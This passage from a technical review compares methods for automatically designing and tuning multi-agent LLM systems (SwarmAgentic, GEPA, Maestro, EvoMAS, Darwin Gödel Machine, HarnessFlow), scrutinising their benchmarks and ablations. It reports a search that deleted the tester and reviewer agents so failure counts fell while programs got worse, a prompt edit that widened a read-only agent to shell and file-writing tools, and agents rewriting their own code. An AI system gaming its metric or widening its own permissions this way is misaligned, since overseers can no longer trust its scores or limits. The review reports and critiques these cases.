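SwarmAgentic's comparison with Meta Agent Search has weaknesses. SwarmAgentic tested about 50 systems, while Meta Agent Search ran for at most 30 iterations. Each SwarmAgentic revision also uses about nine different prompts, more than Meta Agent Search normally uses to create a new agent, though Meta Agent Search's prompts get longer as its archive grows.

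The rival method's scores also look low. It got 29.0% on MGSM with GPT-3.5, while Hu and colleagues reported 53.4% for the same method and model. They also reported 39.0% for debate, which was in their starting archive. If this comparison also used GPT-4o-mini as the meta agent, instead of Hu and colleagues' GPT-4o, that could explain some of the drop.

*SwarmAgentic* does not use AFlow or any prompt optimiser as a baseline. Without a run of OPRO or GEPA on one of its starting systems, we cannot tell how much of the TravelPlanner gain came from better instructions alone.

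### What the two travel planners do

Extra model calls don't explain SwarmAgentic's TravelPlanner result, at least against Meta Agent Search. SwarmAgentic's winning system makes eight calls per request. The printed Meta Agent Search design makes 17, with specialists on the itinerary, budget, dining and activities, 12 rounds of "negotiation" and a final agent that merges the proposals.

That design also has bugs. Each negotiation round starts from the specialist's original proposal and overwrites the previous round's result, so eight of the 12 rounds have no effect. The final agent has to write a plan that meets the traveller's limits, but it receives the four proposals without the traveller's request, so it sees those limits only where a proposal repeats them.

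SwarmAgentic's framework automatically puts the request into every role's prompt, so its systems can't make this mistake. Part of the 23-point gap may therefore come from the framework rather than the swarm. *SwarmAgentic* attributes the gap to the lack of an agent responsible for accommodation. This is also plausible, because many requests include conditions on rooms and minimum stays.

The search reached the winning system by first adding the Quality Assurance Specialist and a step that verifies accommodation, then adding a check on budget and preferences, and finally making the specialist enforce the budget. Success rose from 11% to 22% to 33%. The search used nine training requests, so these figures could be one, two and three successes, which would be weak evidence for choosing one version over another.

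The winning system also has a flaw. Its third step verifies the traveller's accommodation requirements, but the result goes to the restaurant adviser instead of the step that finalises the accommodation plan. A search that selects on scores can keep a step that doesn't do what its name suggests, as with the jumbled feedback in the best ARC agent.

### The ablation as a test of structural change

*SwarmAgentic* also reports results on 20 creative-writing tasks with parts of the method switched off. This comparison is close to a direct test of whether a search should change the agent structure or keep it fixed.

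| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 6.2 |
| Full method | 8.8 |
| No changes to the workflow | 6.7 |
| No changes to the roles | 7.3 |
| No learning from failed changes | 8.4 |

If we take the scores at face value, changing only the roles adds 0.5 to the direct prompt's score, changing only the workflow adds 1.1, and changing both adds 2.6. The combined gain is larger than the 1.6 total of the separate gains, as we would expect from Clune's argument about interacting modules.

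But the same table gives two scores for a run with three particles and five iterations, 6.4 and 6.7. Unless one is a misprint, two runs with identical settings can differ by 0.3, nearly the whole effect of learning from failed changes. The real variation may be larger. Going from five iterations to ten adds 1.9 points with five particles, but only 0.3 or 0.6 with three. A single lucky search with the full settings would explain both that gap and the apparent interaction between roles and workflow. The full method scored 8.5 on the larger writing test, so the 20 tasks aren't misleadingly easy, but that score can't show how a second search would turn out.

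The two switches don't cleanly separate prompts from structure either. Changes to roles include adding new ones, but a new role does nothing until the workflow includes a step for it. With the workflow frozen, the search can add a budget checker that never runs. The frozen workflow was also the model's first draft, whereas someone who prefers local edits would start from a structure that already works well.

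The writing system had smaller leads when it was moved to other models. It beat the best baseline by 0.3 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.3 against 8.0), 0.2 on DeepSeek-V3 and 0.4 on Gemini 1.5. These leads are about as large as the difference between the two identical runs, though the system led on all three models.

### Evolving the code of a programming team

In *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) evolved a system that already worked, using OpenEvolve, an open-source program that evolves code with several separate populations. The system started as a coder, a tester and a reviewer working in sequence on small programs such as Tic-Tac-Toe and Sudoku, and the search made small edits to its code.

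To score a team, a language model reads the record of each run and marks which of 14 kinds of failure occurred, such as an agent ignoring its role or declaring success without checking. The score is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the average number of failures per task. The original team had 38 failures over six tasks, a score of 0.136. After 46 iterations the score was 0.50, or about one failure per task. Cemri and colleagues call this a sevenfold reduction, although it is about sixfold by their own counts.

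The post describes four main changes. Iteration 16 made the prompts restrictive, so the coder could only write code, not plan or explain. Iteration 22 added a fourth agent to verify the work. Iteration 30 addressed each message to a named recipient, and iteration 46 added automatic syntax checks before the reviewer's model call. The post calls the restrictive prompts the most impactful change, but it attributes the biggest wins to verification and communication rather than prompt tweaks. Removing each change in turn would show which claim is right.

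The new score may overstate the improvement. The verifier checks that the code and tests parse, that there are tests, and that they mention a function from the code, but it never runs them. The post gives no score on unseen tasks for this experiment, and counting failures in the transcript doesn't measure how many programs work.

A second run showed that difference clearly. The team had excluded the number of agents from the things the search could change, although the successful run still ended up with an extra one. When they lifted this restriction, the search replaced the tester and reviewer with a second coder. With no agent left to verify the programs, verification failures disappeared and the score again reached about 0.5, but the programs got worse.

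In *Automating Algorithm Discovery* (Part 2), Kadakia, Cemri and colleagues added a held-out test and a verifier that the search could not remove. They ran 50 iterations on 20 olympiad maths problems, once with only accuracy as feedback and once with the failure labels as well, then tested both results on 100 other problems. The first scored 25% and the second 33%, though the post's FAQ gives the gain as six points, not eight. A gap of that size on 100 problems could be due to chance.

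The search given only accuracy as feedback mostly added problem-solving tips to one prompt, while the search given failure labels expanded the chain from three agents to seven. The feedback, and not just the set of permitted changes, seems to have influenced whether the search changed prompts or structure, but it is hard to be sure because each search was run only once.

### Successors with stronger models

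*GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compares SwarmAgentic with AFlow, which the *SwarmAgentic* paper did not do, and uses a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B. Its own method starts from hand-made agents and keeps the five best programs. A model reads two parent programs, along with up to three successes and six failures of each, and writes a complete new program. GRAFT, AFlow and Meta Agent Search could each test about 30 candidates, while SwarmAgentic could test 50.

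The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The second row is the average of the published scores, recalculated without MGSM. The last two rows use a benchmark about predicting a program's input, and only the model that writes the designs changes.

| Setting | Meta Agent Search | AFlow | SwarmAgentic | GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 67.1 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 82.0 |
| The same without MGSM | 72.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 | 80.1 |
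| ARC, average over three other models | 33.2 | 21.7 | 23.9 | 38.1 |
| CRUXEval-I, designs by Qwen3.5-35B | 51.6 | 41.4 | 62.0 | 53.9 |
| CRUXEval-I, designs by gpt-oss-120b | 24.2 | 50.0 | 46.4 | 60.2 |

SwarmAgentic barely beat AFlow, with two thirds more tests, and it beat Meta Agent Search only because of MGSM. The hand-made agents scored between 2.6% and 12.5% on that benchmark, which is very low for a 2026 model on grade-school maths. The likely cause is formatting, because Ebrahimi and colleagues found that good programs converted answers into the type the grader expected, a fix that a person could write in one line. GRAFT's lead also depends heavily on one result, 96.5% on a set of hard calculation questions where the next method got 67.2%.

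An ablation of GRAFT that removed the records of successes and failures gives some idea of what a population adds by itself. It scored 56.7% on ARC, compared with 55.8% for Meta Agent Search and 58.0% for full GRAFT, and with only 200 questions these scores are effectively the same. On MGSM, the records raised the score from 56.7% to 91.6%, mostly because repeated error messages exposed the formatting problem. This agrees with the Meta-Harness experiment, where the improvement also came from access to raw run records.

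*EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different Hu from the first author of Meta Agent Search) combines a population of systems with tighter limits on each change. It stores each system as a structured configuration that lists its agents, models, prompts, tools and connections. A mutation changes only one kind of component. A crossover takes all the connections from one parent and mixes the agents of both. The search runs again for each request, and the best configuration joins the pool for later requests.

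Meta Agent Search resolved 39.1% of issues on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, using Qwen3-Coder-480B. With the same model, a single agent resolved 56.4% and EvoMAS resolved 60.4%. The Meta Agent Search figure comes from a competitor's run, but it suggests that free-form programs don't automatically do better when there is more to design.

EvoMAS is also one of the few methods here tested at matched token budgets. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 29 million tokens, it resolved 42.7%, against 33.6% for one agent working in a loop. Taking the best of ten attempts used 40 million tokens and reached 37.8%. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 31 million tokens, EvoMAS resolved 79.1% and the loop 71.4%. This is the best evidence here that a population search can beat plain repetition at an equal token budget. However, the Claude 4.5 Sonnet comparison doesn't include best-of-ten, which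 was the stronger baseline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The results of the search depend heavily on the starting population. On a set of reasoning tasks, five rounds of evolution reached 47.6% when starting from a pool of human-designed systems and 33.5% when starting from an empty pool. This gap casts doubt on the claim in *SwarmAgentic* that starting from scratch is an advantage.

EvoMAS also found some designs with about 70% fewer agents than the systems in its pool, whereas SwarmAgentic's travel planner and the olympiad solver grew. This is probably because EvoMAS subtracts a penalty for tokens and running time from each system's score, so an extra agent raises the score only if it improves performance by more than the penalty it adds.

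## The case for local edits to a fixed structure

Editing a working system one piece at a time rules out a completely new design, but each edit is easy to try, and any difference in the score can be traced to that edit. Much of the available gain may also lie in the prompts, which can be edited without changing the structure. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) notes that engineers often inherit a system whose structure they can't change because of safety, compliance or auditing requirements. Zhang and colleagues, who built EvoFSM, are more concerned that a model free to rewrite a whole agent can lose an important instruction or break a part that worked.

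### Knowing which change did it

Suppose the trip planner handles 70 of 100 test requests, and 72 after a developer rewords the checker's prompt. Because nothing else changed, the developer can compare the two versions request by request. If the edit fixed four requests and broke two, the developer has six runs to read. If the developer had made six changes at once, separating their effects could require testing up to 64 combinations.

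Noise weakens this argument. If each version passes about 70% of requests and the two are tested on separate requests, the measured difference has a standard error of about 6.5 points with 100 requests per version. Reducing that to one point would take about 4,200 requests per version. Testing both versions on the same requests takes fewer, since both get the same result on most of them. But small edits tend to have small effects, so a developer who knows exactly what changed may still be unable to tell whether it helped.

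An edit's effect also depends on the rest of the system. Testing the earlier switch to numbered errors on its own would have correctly shown its effect with that planner, but the result would have been misleading about numbered errors in general.

Local edits save only some of the work of a search. Rewording a prompt doesn't change the code, so it rarely requires the repair step that Meta Agent Search uses for crashes. But a full test takes about as much computation after a local edit as after a rewrite. *Multi-Agent Design* points out that there are usually no correct answers for the intermediate steps, so a search has to evaluate a new checker prompt by the finished trip plan.

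### How MIPROv2 and GEPA tune prompts

MIPROv2 chooses an instruction and a few worked examples for each model call in a system. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2025), in *Maestro*, describe it as a search guided by a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts how well an untried combination will score. On the trip planner, it would work like this:

1. Run the planner on practice requests and keep the runs that score well. Their inputs and outputs become worked examples for the writing and checking steps.
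2. Have a model write several instructions for each step, using those examples and a summary of the data.
3. Pick one instruction and one set of examples for each step, run the planner on the validation requests, and record the score.
4. Update the surrogate and use it to pick the next combination. It favours combinations that it expects to do well, but also tries some that it knows little about.
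5. When the budget runs out, keep the combination with the best score.

With three instructions and three sets of examples per step, the two-step planner has 81 combinations, and a team of four agents has 6,561. Bai and Shi allowed their version of MIPRO three trials, which is very few for a search that is supposed to learn from earlier trials.

GEPA writes new prompts throughout the search instead of choosing from a list made at the start. Bai and Shi describe its loop, which keeps a pool of prompt versions:

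1. Pick a version from the pool's Pareto frontier. It need not have the best average score.
2. Run the system on a small batch of training tasks (three in their tests), and save the reasoning, tool calls and outputs.
3. Score each run and attach a written comment, such as "the plan costs 960 euros and the limit was 900".
4. Give the records and comments to a second model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites a prompt.
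5. Add the new version to the pool and repeat until the budget runs out.

For teams of agents, Bai and Shi use GEPA to rewrite one agent's prompt at a time while the others stay fixed. Neither MIPROv2 nor GEPA changes the structure. They differ mainly in what they learn from a failure. MIPROv2's surrogate gets a low score, while GEPA's second model can read that the plan went over budget and write a rule about budgets. That rule may fit the three requests it came from better than it fits later ones.

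Both kinds of search can take thousands of runs. Wang and colleagues give GEPA's budget on HotpotQA as 6,438 runs of the system. A 30-iteration Meta Agent Search with 128 validation questions needs about 3,840 runs if each agent answers each question once, although its agents often make many more calls per run.

### Tuning prompts before adding agents

A developer can use extra tokens per question for a longer, better prompt or for more agents. *Multi-Agent Design* compares these options on MATH with Gemini 1.5 Pro. It tests a single agent, with an instruction and a worked example tuned by MIPRO, against self-consistency, self-refinement and debate, all with default prompts. The tuned agent was more accurate for the number of tokens it used. Taking a majority vote over several of its answers raised accuracy further, while the gains from adding agents with default prompts ended much earlier.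 The comparison counts only the tokens used to answer questions, not those used for tuning.

MASS, the method in the same paper, follows from this result. It works in three stages:

1. **Tune prompts in small blocks.** MASS first tunes a single agent. It then tunes the smallest version of each building block, such as two agents and a third that debates their answers.
2. **Search over structures.** It samples ten combinations of blocks, with a cap on the total number of agents, and tests each one three times on the validation tasks.
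3. **Tune prompts again.** It takes the best structure and tunes all its prompts together.

The second stage favours blocks that did well in the first. If $\mathcal{E}(a_0)$ is the tuned single agent's validation score and $\mathcal{E}(a_i)$ is the score of tuned block $i$, then

$$I_i = \frac{\mathcal{E}(a_i)}{\mathcal{E}(a_0)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{I_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{I_j/t}}, \qquad t = 0.05.$$

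Each sampled structure may use block $i$ with probability $p_i$. Suppose debate scores 3% better than the single agent and three other blocks score the same as the single agent. Debate then has a probability of 0.38, and each of the other three has a probability of 0.21. The structures come from a small set in which the blocks have a fixed order. For MATH there are at most 125 structures, so the search space is far smaller than in a search over programs.

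The table shows accuracy on two tasks and the average over all eight, recalculated from the individual scores, with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Stage | MATH | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, plain prompt | 62.3 | 68.8 | 63.5 |
| Single agent, tuned prompt | 79.3 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Best small block, tuned prompts | 80.0 | 80.3 | 74.2 |
| Best sampled structure | 83.0 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| All prompts tuned again | 84.7 | 86.5 | 78.8 |

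Tuning one agent's prompt gave 17 of the 22 points gained on MATH but didn't raise the score on MBPP, which improved only when the system could use larger blocks, including one that runs the code against public tests. The biggest increase in the average score, from 68.0 to 74.2, comes from a stage that tunes prompts and adds agents at the same time, so it can't be credited to prompts alone.

The final design for MATH is cleaner evidence that better prompts can raise the score without a new kind of structure. MASS ended up with nine agents answering in parallel and a majority vote, which is CoT-SC with a better prompt. This scored 84.7%, compared with 77.3% for ordinary CoT-SC with nine answers. On DROP, five tuned agents and a vote scored 90.5, while nine untuned ones scored 74.1. The test sets had only 100 and 200 questions, but the DROP gap is too large for that to explain.

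Tuned prompts do make each call longer. On MATH with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, MASS's system used about 9,900 tokens per question, costing $0.0014, while CoT-SC used about 4,600, costing $0.0010. MASS's search cost another $5.09, enough to answer about 5,000 questions with CoT-SC. Meta Agent Search cost slightly more than MASS, at $5.61 for the search and $0.0016 per question, and scored 72.7% to MASS's 81.0%.

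Results also depend on what the prompt optimiser can change. MASS scored 73.3% on MATH with Flash when its optimiser only rewrote instructions, 78.2% when it added worked examples, and 81.0% with MIPRO, which does both. OPRO searches only over instructions, so its losses to Meta Agent Search on DROP and MGSM may understate what prompt tuning can do.

GPTSwarm puts more weight on the links between agents. It learns them by policy gradient, sampling and running graphs, then making the links in high-scoring graphs more likely. *Multi-Agent Design* reports that with Gemini 1.5 Pro, MASS beat GPTSwarm by 84.7% to 76.0% on MATH and by 91.7% to 85.0% on HumanEval. With Flash, the gaps were 20 and 12 points. But the MASS team ran GPTSwarm themselves, and in three of the four cases it scored below a plain chain-of-thought prompt. Either learning the links helps very little on these tasks, or the team's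 version of GPTSwarm was poor.

### Structural edits from a closed list

EvoFSM allows changes to the structure, but only through four operations on its state machine. The examples in the table are for the trip planner.

| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ADD_STATE | Inserts a new state | Add a budget check after the draft |
| DELETE_STATE | Removes a state | Drop a second hotel search that never changes the plan |
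| MODIFY_TRANSITION | Changes when one state leads to another | Return to the price lookup if a price is missing |
| REVISE_INSTRUCTION | Rewrites the prompt of one state | Tell the checker to quote opening hours |

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to find 2023 reports on the environmental effects of the Three Gorges Dam, but it alternated between searching and browsing until it timed out. EvoFSM added a state to check the documents, which detected that they dated from 2020 and requested a narrower search. In another example, the browsing state summarised articles on car batteries but left out the figures. EvoFSM kept the structure unchanged and changed that state's instructions so that it would copy numbers with their units.

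Zhang and colleagues describe such edits as local, interpretable and reversible, which is mostly fair if someone keeps the old version. But REVISE_INSTRUCTION limits only the location of an edit, not its content, and one bad sentence in a prompt can do a lot of harm. The list of allowed edits is also less restrictive than it seems, because enough additions, deletions and new transitions could build almost any machine within the cap of ten states. A system stays close to its starting point because of the limit of three rounds per query.

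EvoFSM had the best score in 21 of 25 tests, which paired five models with five sets of questions that require several searches. On DeepSearch, the hardest set, it scored 58% with Claude 4 and 45% with GPT-4o, while the best baselines scored 53% and 35%. Its largest loss was on 2WikiMultihopQA with Llama 3 70B, where it scored 75.6% and a baseline scored 85.2%. EvoFSM can run again after a critic rejects its answer, so some of its lead may come from extra attempts.

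An ablation with DeepSeek-V3 compares the closed list with free rewriting.

| Version | DeepSearch | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full EvoFSM | 51.0 | 72.8 |
| Free prompt rewriting, no state machine | 42.0 | 67.9 |
| Hand-made state machine, no edits or memory | 36.0 | 66.5 |
| Neither | 34.0 | 65.1 |

The full version beat free rewriting by nine points on DeepSearch and by 3.2 to 5.0 on the other sets. But the free version removed both the state machine and the restrictions on edits, so the comparison changes two things at once, which is the problem local edits are meant to avoid. A better test would keep the state machine and let a model rewrite any part of it. The paper's reference list also has two entries marked as placeholders to verify, which lowers confidence in the rest.

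EvoFSM depends heavily on its critic, another language model that has no correct answers to check against. If the critic accepts a wrong answer, EvoFSM doesn't repair the faulty design and may store it as a success to reuse on later queries.

### Steps that no prompt can add

Wang and colleagues' main objection to GEPA and MIPROv2 is that both assume a fixed pipeline, so they can't supply a missing tool, a validation step or a better division of the task. In the trip planner, for example, a prompt can ask the checker to add up the prices, but the model will sometimes get the sum wrong. Changing the prompt can't make the planner run code that isn't there, or send a draft back a second time when the code allows only one revision.

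Prompt edits and structural changes are not always clearly distinct, because a prompt can tell a model to check its own work before answering. Yue and colleagues note that better prompts sometimes make up for a weak structure, but that adding a verifier, such as a unit test, can also help.

Maestro, Wang and colleagues' optimiser, alternates between two kinds of step. In a configuration step, it keeps the graph fixed and tunes the prompts, choice of model, tools and settings. In a graph step, it keeps the configuration and tries small changes to the graph. The graph step looks for

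$$G_{t+1} = \arg\max_{G \in \mathcal{N}(G_t),\; d(G, G_t) \le r} \hat{J}\big(G, \tilde{C}(G)\big).$$

$\mathcal{N}(G_t)$ is the set of graphs that a few additions, removals or new links can produce from the current graph $G_t$. $d$ is the distance between a new graph and the current one, and $r$ is the limit on that distance. $\hat{J}$ is a score estimated on a small batch of tasks. $\tilde{C}(G)$ is the old configuration, carried over and briefly tuned to fit the new graph. Maestro accepts the new graph only if its estimated score exceeds the current graph's score by a set margin, which may be zero.

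The brief tuning matters because a useful new step can lower the score until the prompts around it are adjusted, as happened with numbered errors in the trip planner.

Wang and colleagues compared Maestro with GEPA on HotpotQA and on IFBench, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions. All the systems used GPT-4.1 mini.

| Method | HotpotQA | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 69.0 | 52.7 |
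| Maestro, prompts only | 70.3 | 56.1 |
| Maestro, prompts and graph | 72.3 | 59.2 |

On HotpotQA, Maestro added a step that picks out the names to use in the second search. On IFBench, it added one that checks the answer against the user's constraints and asks for another rewrite if needed. MIPROv2 did worse than GEPA and trailed the full version of Maestro by an average of 12 points over the two benchmarks. Maestro also used fewer runs, with its prompt-only result on HotpotQA taking 240, a small fraction of the number GEPA used.

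Wang and colleagues work at RELAI.ai, the company that makes Maestro, and they keep the technical details proprietary. They took the GEPA and MIPROv2 scores from GEPA's paper instead of rerunning those methods, though they used the same data splits and starting designs. The HotpotQA test had 300 questions, so 69.0%, 70.3% and 72.3% are 207, 211 and 217 correct answers. The whole method therefore leads by only ten questions, and the graph change accounts for only six of them. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts scored 55.95% on IFBench, about the same as Maestro's prompt-only result.

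A test on an interviewing agent is better evidence for the objection. The agent had to ask a simulated customer about five areas of their finances, following a set questionnaire. It started as one model with one prompt and completed one interview out of 50. Tuning the prompt and choosing among three models raised this to 33. Maestro then added a variable that lists the areas the agent has finished, which the model receives on every turn, and the agent completed 46. In another test, on a financial question-answering agent, tuning alone raised the score by 19.7 points, while tuning and adding tools for averages, standard deviations and growth rates raised it by 41.3.

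These results count against tuning prompts alone, but not against local edits. The new variable, calculator and validation step are all local edits, like the budget check in the opening example, and Maestro added them without writing a completely new agent.

### Prompt tuning on teams of agents

Prompt changes produced large gains in MASS and Maestro, but Bai and Shi found much smaller gains when they used the multi-agent version of GEPA to tune the prompts in several fixed structures. They ran nine tasks in reasoning, coding and tool use, with Qwen3.5-9B as the agent and a larger model rewriting the prompts. In the independent structure, the agents answer separately and vote. In the sequential structure, each agent passes its work to the next. In the centralised structure, a coordinator hands out the work, and in the decentralised structure, all the agents exchange messages once before settling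 on an answer. The table gives scores before and after tuning.

| Structure | Average of nine tasks | Change | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.9 → 54.1 | +4.2 | 49 → 51 |
| Independent | 58.3 → 57.8 | −0.5 | 76 → 60 |
| Sequential | 58.4 → 58.9 | +0.5 | 74 → 74 |
| Centralised | 56.2 → 57.8 | +1.6 | 66 → 69 |
| Decentralised | 59.0 → 61.3 | +2.3 | 81 → 81 |

No team gained as much from prompt tuning as the single agent did. Every untuned team still beat the tuned single agent on average, so structure mattered more than the prompt here, though the teams made more model calls. On MATH, prompt tuning added two points to a single agent's score, compared with 17 in the MASS experiment. The starting prompts may explain much of that difference. MASS started with little more than a request to think step by step, whereas Bai and Shi first had a model write a detailed prompt for each role.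 Prompt tuning probably helps most when little work has gone into the prompts.

The largest gain in the study fits this explanation. Tuning raised the score of a sequential team built in CrewAI, an agent framework, from 60% to 84% on a test of function calls. In the main comparison, which used a different framework, the sequential team scored 84% on the same test before tuning and 80% afterwards.

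The 16-point loss on MATH occurred even though Bai and Shi kept the new prompts only if they beat the old ones on 25 validation examples, where each example is worth four points. They suggest that uncoordinated changes to parallel agents may cancel out, but these agents never communicate, so their changes can interact only through the vote. The new prompts may have made the agents agree on the same wrong answers, or may have happened to suit those 25 problems. Without this result, the independent team would have gained about 1.5 points on average.

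Larger teams benefited less. On HotpotQA and LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the average gain fell from 2.4 points with two agents to 0.6 with four, and became a loss of 2.1 with ten. The centralised team of ten dropped from 17% to 5% on HotpotQA. The average gain was larger with a fixed JSON-style message format (4.3 points) than with free text (1.6 points), but the fixed-format teams started lower and still scored slightly less after tuning, at 22.1% compared with 22.8%.

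All of these figures look noisy. In the main comparison, tuning changed the HotpotQA scores of the four teams by −1, −1, −9 and +12 points, in the order of the table. In the message-format experiment, the scores of the same four structures with free text changed by +8, 0, +1 and −2 points. The two experiments may have used different message formats, but with swings this large, it is risky to conclude much from any one search. Average gains of two points or less on 25 training examples are weak evidence either way about whether prompt tuning can help teams.

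The published prompts also show that an edit can change more than its label suggests. In a team of agents that repairs software, one agent was responsible for navigating the code. Its original prompt listed three tools for reading and searching and included an instruction not to edit files. After tuning, the prompt listed tools for writing files and running shell commands, and it no longer banned editing. Bai and Shi state that the tools themselves did not change, so the agent may not have been able to use the new ones. In a system where it could, rewording one prompt would have turned a read-only agent into one that edits code, without changing the diagram of the team.

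## Revising an existing agent's whole program, version by version

Many methods published in 2026 fall between whole-design search and local edits. A model may change any part of the agent's code, including its loop and its tools, but each new version starts from one that already works. If a new trip planner adds a budget check and rewrites the price lookup, a developer can still compare it with its parent, line by line and request by request. It is less clear which version should be the parent, how much of the code the model changes in practice, and whether the new version can do anything its parent couldn't.

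### AFlow's tree of workflows

AFlow, from 2024, is an early example. It keeps its workflows in a tree, where each one is linked to the workflow it came from, and uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from Go programs. The search repeats four steps:

1. **Select.** Choose a workflow from the tree, favouring high scores but leaving others some chance.
2. **Expand.** Have a model rewrite it in a single call, using a written summary of past changes and their scores.
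3. **Evaluate.** Run the new workflow on the validation tasks.
4. **Record.** Store what changed and how the score moved, so that later calls can use it.

Suppose the original trip planner scores 70. One revision adds a budget check and scores 73, and another adds a second hotel search and scores 69. The next revision will probably start from the version that scored 73, but it may start from the original instead. In either case, the model will read in the summary that adding a second hotel search lowered the score.

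AFlow changes less of the program than later methods do. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that AFlow changes how it combines a fixed set of operators but leaves the execution loop, state handling and tool interfaces the same. AFlow's tests covered single-turn questions, maths and code generation, where those parts matter less than they do for an agent that has to recover from a failed tool call.

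### Agents that edit their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark test. Their system has no separate meta agent, because the coding agents it improves also write the changes. The first agent is a frozen model with two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views or replaces whole files. Each of 80 iterations then works like this:

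1. **Choose a parent.** The search favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. **Propose a feature.** The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and decides what to add.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. **Test the child.** The child tries ten tasks, then a larger set if it can still edit code. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

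The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive.

On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The second gain is almost a third smaller, probably because the search had picked the agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks. The SWE-bench result was not checked this way, since it was measured on the tasks that guided the search.

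The improvements were ordinary engineering. The revised editing tool could show selected lines and replace a single piece of text. The workflow gained repeated attempts, which cost more per task, and another model call to choose the best one. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept the initial agent simple. It could only overwrite whole files, which left a lot of room for improvement.

Still, the changes carried over to another model and another benchmark. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the final one solved 59.5%. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent from the Polyglot search. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, where the Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench.

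Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with two parts removed, one at a time. In one ablation, the original agent wrote every change, much like the fixed meta agent in Meta Agent Search, and scores improved early and then levelled off. In the other, the search had no archive and always revised the latest version that could still edit code, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full method scored higher than either ablation on both benchmarks.

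The ablation without an archive is a weak baseline, because a developer who made a bad edit would go back to the best earlier version. A search that always revised its best version so far would be a fairer baseline. Two agents in the winner's ancestry, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents, which gives some support for keeping weaker versions. But one SWE-bench run takes about two weeks, so measuring how much two identical searches differ would be slow.

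The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, changes how the search picks which agent to revise. An agent can score well and still be bad at improving itself, so this method rates an agent by how its descendants perform instead of by its own score. Suppose one trip planner scores 74 but its revisions average 66, while another scores 70 and its revisions average 75. The method would prefer to revise the second.

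### Letting the proposer choose, or choosing for it

In Meta-Harness, the coding agent chooses which version to build on and can read the full record of every earlier version. Two other groups have since run Meta-Harness as a baseline, which gives a more independent view of its results.

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, used this method to improve a small open-source coding agent running on Qwen3.5-35B, with Claude Opus 4.8 proposing the changes. The agent's score rose from 61.0% to 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified and from 58.3% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a more varied set. It rose by only 2.3 points on tasks in languages other than Python, which the search had never used. A similar method in which Qwen proposed its own changes reached 65.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the same search budget. Training Qwen on Opus's successful solutions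 helped less than having Opus propose changes to the agent. It gave 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified and lowered the scores on the other two benchmarks.

HarnessFlow also has a coding agent rewrite the whole program, but a formula picks the parent. It considers the five best versions so far and chooses version $i$ with probability

$$\pi(i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}} + \varepsilon\,\frac{1/(1+d_i)}{\sum_j 1/(1+d_j)}.$$

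Here $q_i$ is the validation score and $d_i$ is the number of children the version already has. The first term favours high scores, and the second favours versions that the search has rarely revised. The default $\varepsilon$ is 0.35. The method sets $\tau$ to about one standard error of the scores, so differences that could easily be noise have little influence.

Suppose only two trip planners are available. One scores 0.74 and has three children, and the other scores 0.70 and has none. With $\tau = 0.04$, the score term alone would pick the first planner 73% of the time. The full formula picks it 55% of the time and picks the planner with no children the other 45%.

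Hong and colleagues gave HarnessFlow and Meta-Harness the same coding agent and 15 candidates per benchmark. The finished agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, as did Codex, OpenAI's hand-built coding agent. TAU2-bench tests conversations with a simulated customer.

| | Starting agent | Codex | Meta-Harness | HarnessFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU2-bench | 64.0 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 81.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.1 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
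| Average of six benchmarks | 58.6 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 69.5 |
| Average cost per task | $0.45 | $0.56 | $0.35 | $0.23 |

Both searched agents beat Codex on average and cost less to run, excluding the cost of the search. HarnessFlow leads Meta-Harness by four points, but the two differ in more than the formula for choosing parents. HarnessFlow also gives the coding agent a library of 21 ready-made modules for jobs such as keeping notes and shortening long observations. Without the library, HarnessFlow's average on three benchmarks fell from 65.0% to 63.4%.

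In an ablation of the formula on TAU2-bench, AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) and SWE-bench Verified, HarnessFlow averaged 79.3% with the default mixture, 73.9% with only the score term and 73.7% with only the exploration term. Meta-Harness averaged 73.4% on the same benchmarks, so HarnessFlow's lead almost disappears unless both terms are present. That is a surprisingly large effect for a rule that chooses among five good versions, especially since the coding agent can copy code from any version. The reported margins of error don't include the variation between searches, so the default setting may have benefited from a lucky search. When Hong and colleagues repeated both searches with the stronger GPT-5.4, HarnessFlow's average lead over Meta-Harness was 1.9 points.

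### Which changes help

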